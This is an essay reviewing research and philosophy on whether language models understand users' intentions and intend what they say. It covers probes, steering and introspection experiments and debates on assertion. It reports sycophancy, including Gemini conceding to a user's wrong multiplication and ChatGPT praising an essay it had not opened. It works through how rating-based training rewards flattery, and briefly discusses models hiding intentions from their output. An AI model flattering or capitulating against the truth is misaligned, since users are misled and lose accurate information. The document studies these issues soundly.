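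Kunievsky and Evans then divided the variation in each model's answers into three shares. Suppose a model's estimates for a short drive average 20 minutes with one wording of the question and 22 with another, and its estimates for a long drive average 40 and 42. The averages for the two drives are 21 and 41, so the difference between the drives contributes a variance of 100. The difference in wording contributes 1. If answers to an identical question have a variance of 24, the total variance is 125. The drive then accounts for 80% of the variation, the wording for about 1%, and the remaining 19% is unexplained.

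What the user wanted to know explained about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models' answers and about 50% in the three larger models' answers. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The smallest models' answers varied so much when they answered the same question repeatedly that neither the question nor its wording explained much of the variation.

This evidence comes entirely from behaviour, and Kunievsky and Evans use "intent" in an unusual sense, defining it by the distribution of answers a user wants. Someone who asks whether a fair coin will land heads therefore has the same intent as someone who asks whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive, provided both want a 1 or a 0. A currency converter that accepted many phrasings could score very well without representing anyone's purpose.

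Changing an income in a question about tax also changes the question's meaning, so the measure shows whether a model tracks something close to sentence meaning. Kunievsky and Evans mention a traveller who asks how to get to the gate for flight 718 when she wants the fastest route to Terminal B. A model would have to go beyond her words to recognise what she wants, and their experiment doesn't test whether models can do this.

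### What speakers suggest and take back

In philosophy, an implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and she replies that she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Her reply suggests that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, she cancels the suggestion without contradicting anything she has said.

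Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 271 implicatures, each paired with a cancellation, and had linguists check them. They wrote many of the cancellations themselves and took others from the speakers in real conversations. They asked models whether the suggested interpretation was true or false, and asked people to rate how likely it was. A model passed the test if the cancellation lowered the probability it gave the interpretation. The table shows how often people passed, and how often two of the models did in versions that reason before answering.

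| | People | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the suggestion in an invented exchange | 91% | 81% | 77% |
| Recognised it in a real telephone conversation | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| Responded to the cancellation in an invented exchange | 97% | 82% | 95% |
| Responded to it in a real telephone conversation | 92% | 36% | 84% |

Both models did much worse than people at recognising suggestions in real conversations, but the method makes the size of the gap uncertain. The right answer in the recognition test was always "true", so a model that tends to answer "true" will score well. The smallest Qwen 3 model, without reasoning, never selected "true" and scored zero on every type of implicature. A small Gemma model scored 70% on the real conversations, but it accepted 92% of the same interpretations without being given the conversations. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues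 report a best score of 60% on real conversations, but only among the largest models. In their full results, a Qwen model with four billion parameters scored 78%, the same as people.

GPT-5.4's low score for cancellations may also be partly due to how it was measured. The researchers could calculate exact probabilities for the open models, but for GPT-5.4 they had to count its answers in ten attempts. If it answered "false" all ten times before the speaker cancelled the suggestion, its count of "true" answers was already zero and couldn't fall afterward.

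Even when a model interprets a sentence correctly, that doesn't show that it considered the speaker. Two large models accepted "not all" as part of the meaning of every test sentence with "some", without being shown the sentences. The Rational Speech Act model derives this interpretation from what the speaker could have said instead, but a language model could have learned it as a fact about how people use "some". People may sometimes rely on a remembered interpretation too, so this doesn't distinguish the models from every human listener.

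### Finding an intention inside the network

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for the user's intention inside six open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. As in the birdhouse example, each message began with words that showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism, such as "I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt". It then presented one of 60 objects in the same wording for both kinds of message. Kwon trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the kind of message from the model's activity just before it replied.

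The probe was right every time in all six models, even for opening phrases it hadn't been trained on. A classifier given only which words the message contained did no better than chance. In the smallest model, the probe was right 74% of the time in an early layer and 100% of the time two-thirds of the way through, so the network seems to compute the distinction gradually. The probe also succeeded with two models that had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

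Sometimes the sender didn't state a preference but implied one. A birdhouse that was a birthday present for someone's mother suggested the sender wanted appreciation, and one for a portfolio suggested he wanted criticism. In these cases, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier that used only words.

The replies often failed to reflect this information. When senders wanted recognition, three of the models avoided offering unwanted feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. A user who got unwanted criticism might conclude that the model had missed her point, even though the probe could detect it in the network.

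Decoding shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Kwon therefore changed the activity of the models while they were replying, pushing it in a direction associated with wanting recognition. In the smallest model, the share of replies without unwanted feedback rose from 65% to 98%. This is stronger evidence than decoding, but there are reasons to doubt that Kwon had found the representation of intent that the model normally uses:

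- Pushing the activity in the layer where the probe first reached 100% had no clear effect. Kwon had to search for a later layer that worked.
- The same change also reduced feedback for people who had asked for it, from 77% of replies to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in another. The change may simply have discouraged criticism. Kwon replies that the direction associated with giving feedback is a different one, almost at right angles to it.
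- None of 48 random changes of the same size had as large an effect, but the margin was narrow. In a test with 24 messages, Kwon's direction made a difference of 14 replies, and the most effective random one made a difference of 13.
- When senders wanted either sympathy or practical help, the probe could still tell them apart 71% to 86% of the time, but random changes affected the replies about as much as the learned direction did.

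Even if further work showed that models use this information, the information might not represent anyone's mind. A spam filter may act on an internal score that indicates whether the sender wants your money, but we wouldn't say the score represents the sender's desires, because it only classifies messages.

A better test would involve two people with different intentions. For example, a user could forward a message from her brother, who wants praise for his birdhouse, and ask for a list of the birdhouse's flaws so that she can repair it. A network that represents people's intentions should attribute each intention to the right person. Even then, it would represent only that the user wants criticism. On Sperber's account, to understand her, the network would also have to represent that she intends it to recognise what she wants.

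### Switching off part of the network

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same internal resources to work out what people think and what they mean. There would be no reason to expect this overlap if models relied on a separate habit for each kind of indirect remark.

They first compared the scores of 48 models on 22 sets of mindreading questions and 16 sets of questions about interpreting language in context. Models that did better on one kind tended to do better on the other (r = 0.68). Mindreading scores also predicted interpretation scores better than tests of general language ability did. But a correlation between scores can't show that the two abilities share a mechanism, since a more capable model may simply be better at both. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore intervened in 20 of the models:

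1. They gave each model stories that call for mindreading and comparison stories that don't. In one of the first, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In one of the second, printed bus timetables are out of date, so they misrepresent the world although nobody in the story has a false belief.
2. They identified the units of the network whose activity differed most between the two sets, up to 1% of all units.
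3. They set the activity of these units to zero and tested the model again.
4. They did the same with an equal number of units that hardly distinguished the stories.

Switching off the units that distinguished the stories reduced scores for both mindreading and interpretation more than switching off comparison units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" that the two abilities share resources. The difference was small, though. The estimated effect on mindreading was 0.25 when they compared the altered models with intact ones, but only 0.06 when they compared the two kinds of altered model. If these figures are on the same scale, most of the drop in scores would have come from switching off any units at all.

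It is also unclear what the shared resources do. Switching off the same units did similar harm to the models' ability to track objects. To work out where Tom will look for his keys, a model must track where they were when he left, so the units may record the movements of objects rather than anyone's beliefs. Another set of stories, about irony and deceit, is the most relevant to what speakers mean. The units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found with these stories did not have the predicted effect, a result they describe as puzzling.

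### Predicting a character and adapting to a partner

Tom and Sam are characters in stories, and neither is talking to the model. Someone can be good at predicting what the characters in a novel will think and still not notice that the person they are talking to is bored. In a conversation, nobody describes what the other person has seen, and what that person knows changes as the conversation goes on.

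Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested something closer to conversation by asking a model to choose what a listener would do. They used Concordia, a program in which a language model plays characters in a simulated setting. In one scene, a character asks another, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, he should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. If both know it, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect him to take the question literally, as asking whether the window can be opened despite the broken handle.

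The model, GPT-4o-mini, often chose the wrong action from four options in the 200 simulations. It did no better when its instructions stated what each character knew about the other's knowledge, which suggests it wasn't using that information to interpret the question. But it was a small model from 2024, and some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, a speaker who knows the handle is broken may still be asking the listener to try. The partner was also simulated, so the model was still choosing actions for a character.

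Kwon's models at least replied to messages written as if to them, but nobody was waiting for the reply, and each exchange ended after it. A test of adaptation would keep a user's words the same and change what she has seen, much as Townrow and Krupenye changed what the bonobos' partner had seen. Suppose a chatbot editing a user's report has moved the summary to the end, and she then asks it to delete the last paragraph. She means the summary if she has seen the new version, and the paragraph that used to come last if she hasn't. To delete the right one, the chatbot has to take account of what she believes about the report, even though her belief may be false.

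A fixed rule, such as going by the version she last opened, would also work here. Researchers could make it less likely that the chatbot is following such a rule by varying how she finds out about changes. They could also see what the chatbot does after a mistake. If she complains that it has deleted the wrong paragraph, a chatbot that adapts should restore the text and also interpret her next request differently.

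### Whether the user must model the system

The user may ask for the deletion without considering how the chatbot interprets her, but this needn't prevent it from understanding her. A historian can understand a letter whose writer never imagined the historian reading it, so a receiver can understand a sender who has no view of the receiver's mind. If a chatbot worked out what its users intended, it would understand them even if they didn't model it.

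In Grice's sense, a user means something by her request only if she intends the chatbot to respond partly because it recognises what she wants. Someone who types "weather Leeds" into a search box probably doesn't intend this and expects the program to respond mechanically. If a user thinks of a chatbot in the same way, it might still infer what she wants, as a nurse infers pain from a groan. Her words would keep their sentence meaning, but she wouldn't be addressing anyone.

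Some messages require the chatbot to represent what the user believes about it. Suppose a user wrongly believes that the chatbot can see her screen and asks, "Why has this gone red?" The chatbot could guess at the cause, but to clear up the misunderstanding it has to recognise that she thinks it can see her screen. The user would avoid the problem if she knew what the chatbot had access to.

Knowing how a system responds also helps people phrase their instructions. When Kwon told the smallest model to consider what the person was looking for, the share of replies without unwanted feedback fell from 65% to 45%. Telling the model explicitly what the sender wanted raised the share to 93%. Users can learn from such results to say exactly what they want, and doing so only requires them to predict the system's replies, not to assume that it has beliefs or intentions.

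## Whether language models intend what they say

When a chatbot replies to a user, the chatbot is the sender and the user is the receiver. Suppose a passenger asks whether the 8:15 to Leeds is running, and the chatbot outputs "No, it isn't running today." The sentence is true or false, and she can plan her morning around it, whatever produced it. A station clerk who gave the same answer would also intend her to believe it, and to believe it partly because she recognises that he is telling her so. Matching the clerk's words is not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot has such an intention. Researchers who study apes look for evidence of intention in what an animal does before and after it signals, and we can try the same tests on a language model.

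### The tests used for apes

Hobaiter and Byrne inferred a chimpanzee's goal from what made it stop gesturing. A chatbot stops at the end of every reply, whether or not the reply helped the user, and usually can't try again until the user writes back, so this method reveals little about its goals in ordinary chats. The method works better for systems that carry out long tasks, such as one that keeps editing a program until the program runs, although that goal doesn't concern anyone's understanding.

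Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, warns against assuming that chatbots have no goals. Learning to predict the next word may not give them any, but further training arguably gives them implicit ones, such as following instructions. A user's request may add others. The chatbot may therefore have the goal of answering the question about the train, but it doesn't follow that it has a goal about what the passenger believes.

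A chimpanzee may try again when a gesture fails, and chatbots rephrase an explanation when a user says she hasn't understood. But people do this constantly in the texts from which the models learn, so the chatbots may be imitating them. Piwek asked Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o to multiply two large numbers, then challenged their answers. Gemini always agreed that the user was right, even when he was clearly wrong. If it had the goal of getting the user to believe the right answer, it abandoned that goal at the first objection. ChatGPT said after each challenge that it would recompute. Piwek thinks neither system behaved like a speaker who cares about what he has contributed to a conversation. That seems harsh on ChatGPT, since a careful speaker might also recheck a disputed answer. The tests were informal and used systems from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

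Chatbots do better at adjusting to an audience. A chatbot asked to explain gravity to a six-year-old will use short words. The networks that Kwon studied encoded whether a sender wanted recognition or criticism, even when their replies ignored it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) offers an explanation. Inferring what kind of person probably wrote a text, and what that person was trying to convey, helps a model predict how the text continues. The model can represent these intentions, and they can then influence its output much as a writer's own intentions influence hers.

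But the intentions may belong to a writer whom the model is imitating. A novelist can write a letter from one character to another that suits its recipient, without intending to inform either character. The model has learned from many texts that people adapted to their readers, so it can reproduce the adaptation whether or not it has an audience in mind. The same behaviour is better evidence of intention in an ape, because apes didn't learn to gesture from records of human conversation.

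The hardest test is for overtness. Scott-Phillips wanted to see whether apes would signal openly when they had reason to and covertly when they didn't. Researchers could tell a chatbot to help a user solve a puzzle without letting her notice the help, and it might well produce a subtle hint. But that would be weak evidence of intent, because the instruction itself tells the chatbot to hide something, and it could have learned to write such hints from detective stories. An ordinary chat offers no contrast between open and covert signals, because the program presents everything the model outputs as a reply to the user. An ape has to make its gesture overt, perhaps by catching someone's eye, but the designers of a chat window have already done this for the model. Piwek uses the term "the chatbot conceit" for designers' framing of automatically generated text as dialogue, which makes the system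 appear to speak.

Bonard's *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* draws a similar warning from ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions. People easily thought it was communicating with them, but anyone who knew how it worked could see they were mistaken. Bonard compares this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to movements his questioners didn't know they were making. ELIZA's tricks were easy to find, but as Bonard says, the matter is more complicated with large language models, and researchers have had to look for evidence inside the networks.

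### Words planned ahead

In 2025 Anthropic described how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a line that ended with "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". The researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line, because models produce text roughly a word at a time.

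To find out whether the model used these patterns, the researchers changed them. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally continued with a peaceful night. When they activated the pattern for "green" at the line break, it produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and when they activated the pattern for "rabbit", the moon lit the path of a lone white rabbit. They did this in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the word they had chosen. The planned word also affected the words that led up to it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

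The couplet experiment is good evidence that the model sometimes selects a word well before producing it. It also weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. But Grice's account also requires an intention about an audience, and a plan to use a word is only a plan about the text. Someone who makes up a couplet on a solitary walk may choose the rhyme first and intend that nobody ever hear it. A chess program also looks several moves ahead without intending its opponent to understand anything. Nothing in the couplet experiment required the model to represent a reader.

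An intention to be understood should depend on the audience. Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot about the 8:15 train, which isn't running. Researchers could look for activity in the model that occurs before the reply only when she doesn't know this. They would then have to show that removing the activity stops the chatbot from telling her. If her next message showed that she thought the answer was about a different train, the activity should return and prompt a correction. This would establish only that the chatbot intended to inform her. Researchers would need another test to show that it also wanted her to recognise that it was informing her.

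### Words put into a model's reply

People usually notice when they have said the wrong word. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can distinguish a word they produced from one that somebody else put into their reply:

1. The model reads a sentence, and the researcher asks what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
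3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. In some trials, the researcher also adds a pattern of activity associated with "bread" to the model's processing of the conversation before the reply.

Without the added pattern, models typically called the word an accident. With it, they more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have a similar effect, so the models' answers depended on their activity before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

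Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism that checks whether a word fits what the model's earlier activity made likely. This would be useful in a chatbot because people sometimes insert text into its replies to get round its restrictions. It would also give the chatbot a modest way to distinguish an intended word from a slip, as a typist does when she notices that she has hit the wrong key. But the check concerns only the model's own output. Grice's man at the murder scene shows that someone can know which handkerchief he meant to leave without telling the detective anything by leaving it.

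Lindsey describes the models' awareness of their internal states as "highly unreliable". In a related experiment, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified a concept he had added to their activity only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. He also warns that the models' training texts often include people's descriptions of their own thoughts, which give the models a "playbook" for sounding introspective. The invented reasons for saying "bread" are less damaging, because people do something similar. Piwek quotes Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that most of the reasons people give for their actions are rationalisations after the fact.

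In another of Lindsey's experiments, models copied out a sentence after being told to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Activity associated with the word was stronger than when they were told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the activity fell to its ordinary level by the network's final layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence. To hide its intentions, a system would need some ability to keep its internal states out of its output, but keeping a reader from recognising an intention is much harder than keeping "aquariums" out of a sentence.

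*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) continues this work and argues that models trained beyond predicting text recognise and react to their own output. In one experiment, Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, answered a question and then judged whether researchers had written the start of its answer. The instructions gave the chance of this as 50% and suggested signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style. A model could judge correctly just by reading the answer. Lindsey's comparison is more informative about earlier intentions, because he kept the text the same and changed only the activity that preceded it.

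### Whether a model can assert anything

The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah argues that people who deny that language models have communicative intentions rely on strong Gricean assumptions about what it takes to be competent in a language. He thinks these assumptions are too demanding and that evidence about people has already undermined them. Without these assumptions, he finds no good reason in how the models work to think they lack communicative intentions.

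Anyone who requires a chatbot to manage four nested mental states should require the same of a six-year-old, which is a good reason to set a lower standard. But a model may not meet the lower standard either. On Moore's less demanding version of Grice's account, a speaker still has to want someone's attention and then a response. The experiments with rhymes and inserted words don't show that a model wants either.

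Other philosophers ask whether a model can make an assertion, which is roughly to put something forward as true and answer for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that a system produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They say that a model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix this, but people still can't sanction the model. If a clerk wrongly says that a train is running, passengers can blame him and stop believing him. Users can give a chatbot a bad rating, and its developers may then change it, but it is debatable whether this sanctions the chatbot or just repairs it.

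Butlin and Viebahn add that a person can use a model to make an assertion by proxy. A railway company could answer for what its chatbot tells passengers. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a gap in responsibility arises because the commitments people make in speech hold between the particular parties to a conversation. *Chatting with Bots* proposes that chatbots are "proto-assertors", somewhere between ordinary speakers and mere printers.

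Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot assert because they cannot cooperate. His argument depends on what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from a conversation and to speak accordingly:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models can't have it.
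3. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.
4. Present language models therefore can't assert anything.

Almotahari defends the second premise by appealing to what we owe chatbots. He does this rather than claiming that models lack beliefs or intentions, because an opponent could answer that they have other states that do the same job. If you walk away while someone is in the middle of a sentence, you owe them an apology or an explanation, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is responding. Almotahari says that a person who receives discursive respect in a joint activity and doesn't return it is mooching. Since users don't owe chatbots discursive respect, he concludes that users aren't receiving any from them.

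This inference is doubtful. Almotahari allows that an adult may show discursive respect to a young child who doesn't owe it in return, because the adult is a caretaker. A chatbot could be an exception too, if its role is to serve users who owe it nothing. He suggests that people deserve such respect because disrespect can hurt them, for instance by making them feel small, and that present models can't be hurt this way. That would explain why nobody wrongs a chatbot by closing the tab, but it doesn't show that the chatbot gave no weight to what the user wanted.

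Almotahari also uses his conclusion to question whether models know what sentences mean. Following Michael Dummett, he compares truth with winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players aim to win, wouldn't fully understand winning. Similarly, he thinks understanding truth involves knowing how to use it to regulate what one asserts. An injured violinist may still know how to play a sonata she can't currently play, and she would regain the ability if her hand healed. A model, he says, would instead need to gain something it has never had, a vulnerability that gives others a reason to respect it. It is hard to see how becoming vulnerable would teach a model what truth is.

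His argument allows that people can learn from chatbots. He compares their outputs to a reliable clock or an animal's signal, from which people can learn without anyone giving their word. The passenger may therefore learn that her train isn't running even if the chatbot has asserted nothing.

### Whether useful prediction is enough

Dennett, who set out the five interpretations of the vervet's alarm call, used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as rational and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. On his view, if this works reliably enough, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and no hidden fact is needed to make its intentions real. A passenger, for example, may predict that the chatbot will mention the replacement bus because it "knows" about the bus and "wants" to help. Frankish (2024), in *What are large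 language models doing?*, sees a dilemma, because treating models as having beliefs and desires helps us considerably to predict them, yet it seems implausible that they have desires to communicate.

Realists reply that successful prediction doesn't show that two systems have the same kind of state. Almotahari points out that people say a thermostat thinks the room is cold or a printer says the ink is low. We can understand these remarks without supposing that either machine is rational. He thinks a person's beliefs and desires provide a different kind of explanation, one that shows why her actions make sense from her point of view. He notes that Dennett himself accepted that we stretch psychological words when we apply them to simple artefacts.

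Dennett's defenders can answer that an engineer can easily predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, whereas nobody can predict a chatbot's reply by following its billions of connections. But even if prediction is enough to justify attributing intentions, we have to ask which intentions improve the prediction. With the vervets, Dennett looked for cases in which a higher-order interpretation would predict something a simpler one wouldn't. We might suppose that the chatbot aims only to produce an answer its user will approve of, or that it intends her to believe the train isn't running and to recognise that it is telling her so. Both suppositions predict the same sentence about the 8:15, so that sentence gives no support to the more Gricean one.

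The same problem arises when models communicate with each other. Suppose hundreds of agents post messages on a shared board and divide a task among themselves. Their coordination alone wouldn't show that any agent intended another to recognise its intentions, because each could be using the others' messages only as data.

### Answers that people like

The two suppositions about the chatbot lead to different predictions when a user would approve of something false. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and raters may prefer a reply because it is true, but also because it flatters or agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

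Gemini's concessions about multiplication and ChatGPT's praise for an essay it hadn't opened are examples, though Piwek didn't test whether ratings had caused Gemini's concessions. But training doesn't always make models eager to please. Some of the models Kwon tested often gave unwanted feedback to people who were hoping for recognition. Recognition isn't sycophantic in itself, since something a person has made, such as a birdhouse, may deserve it.

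A made-up example separates what such answers are worth from what they mean. Suppose writers ask a chatbot whether their essays are ready to send to an agent, and half of the essays are. Raters, who only skim the essays, score the replies out of ten:

| | Essay is ready | Essay isn't ready |
|---|---|---|
| "It's ready" | 9 | 7 |
| "It needs work" | 4 | 5 |

A truthful chatbot would average (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7. One that always answered "It's ready" would average (9 + 7) ÷ 2 = 8, so training on these scores favours flattery. The flattering reply has no informational content, because an essay that receives it is no more likely to be ready than any other. Once writers learn to ignore the reply, it has no functional content either, because they do the same thing whatever the chatbot outputs. But "It's ready" still means in English that the essay is ready, and it is false half the time. The writer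 may enjoy the praise and then lose her chance with the agent, so the reply's value depends on which of these effects we count.

Now suppose the raters read the essays carefully and rate "It's ready" only 2 when it is false. Constant flattery then averages 5.5, while the truthful policy still averages 7. If writers also do better by acting on the replies, "It's ready" gains the functional content that the essay is ready. The English sentence means the same thing under both sets of ratings, but only the second set gives the output a history in which its truth explains its success.

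Raters might instead reward agreement. If a chatbot learned to output "You're right" whenever a user objected, the condition that best explained its success would be that the user disagreed, not that she was right. One could say that the output therefore has the functional content "you disagree", which would be true even when the user had got her sum wrong. But she already knows that she disagrees, so she doesn't use the reply to find out. If she simply enjoys winning the argument, the reply works more as a reward than as a report. It is then doubtful, in Butlin and Viebahn's terms, that the output has a descriptive function at all.

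Almotahari considers the common charge that models are "bullshitters" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, indifferent to whether what they say is true. He thinks this may be too generous, because a human bullshitter at least knows that truth ought to matter. But a model's indifference, if that is the right word, depends partly on its training. In the example, only the careful raters reward truth, though neither group of raters gives the chatbot an intention to be understood.

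Real models first learn from people's writing, and developers may then train them both for correctness and on ratings, so it can be hard to say which part of this training history explains a particular reply. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) questions whether theories of what a model's internal states represent need to appeal to such histories. If they don't, a network might represent that an essay is poor even though raters have rewarded it for outputting "It's ready", and that sentence would still be false.
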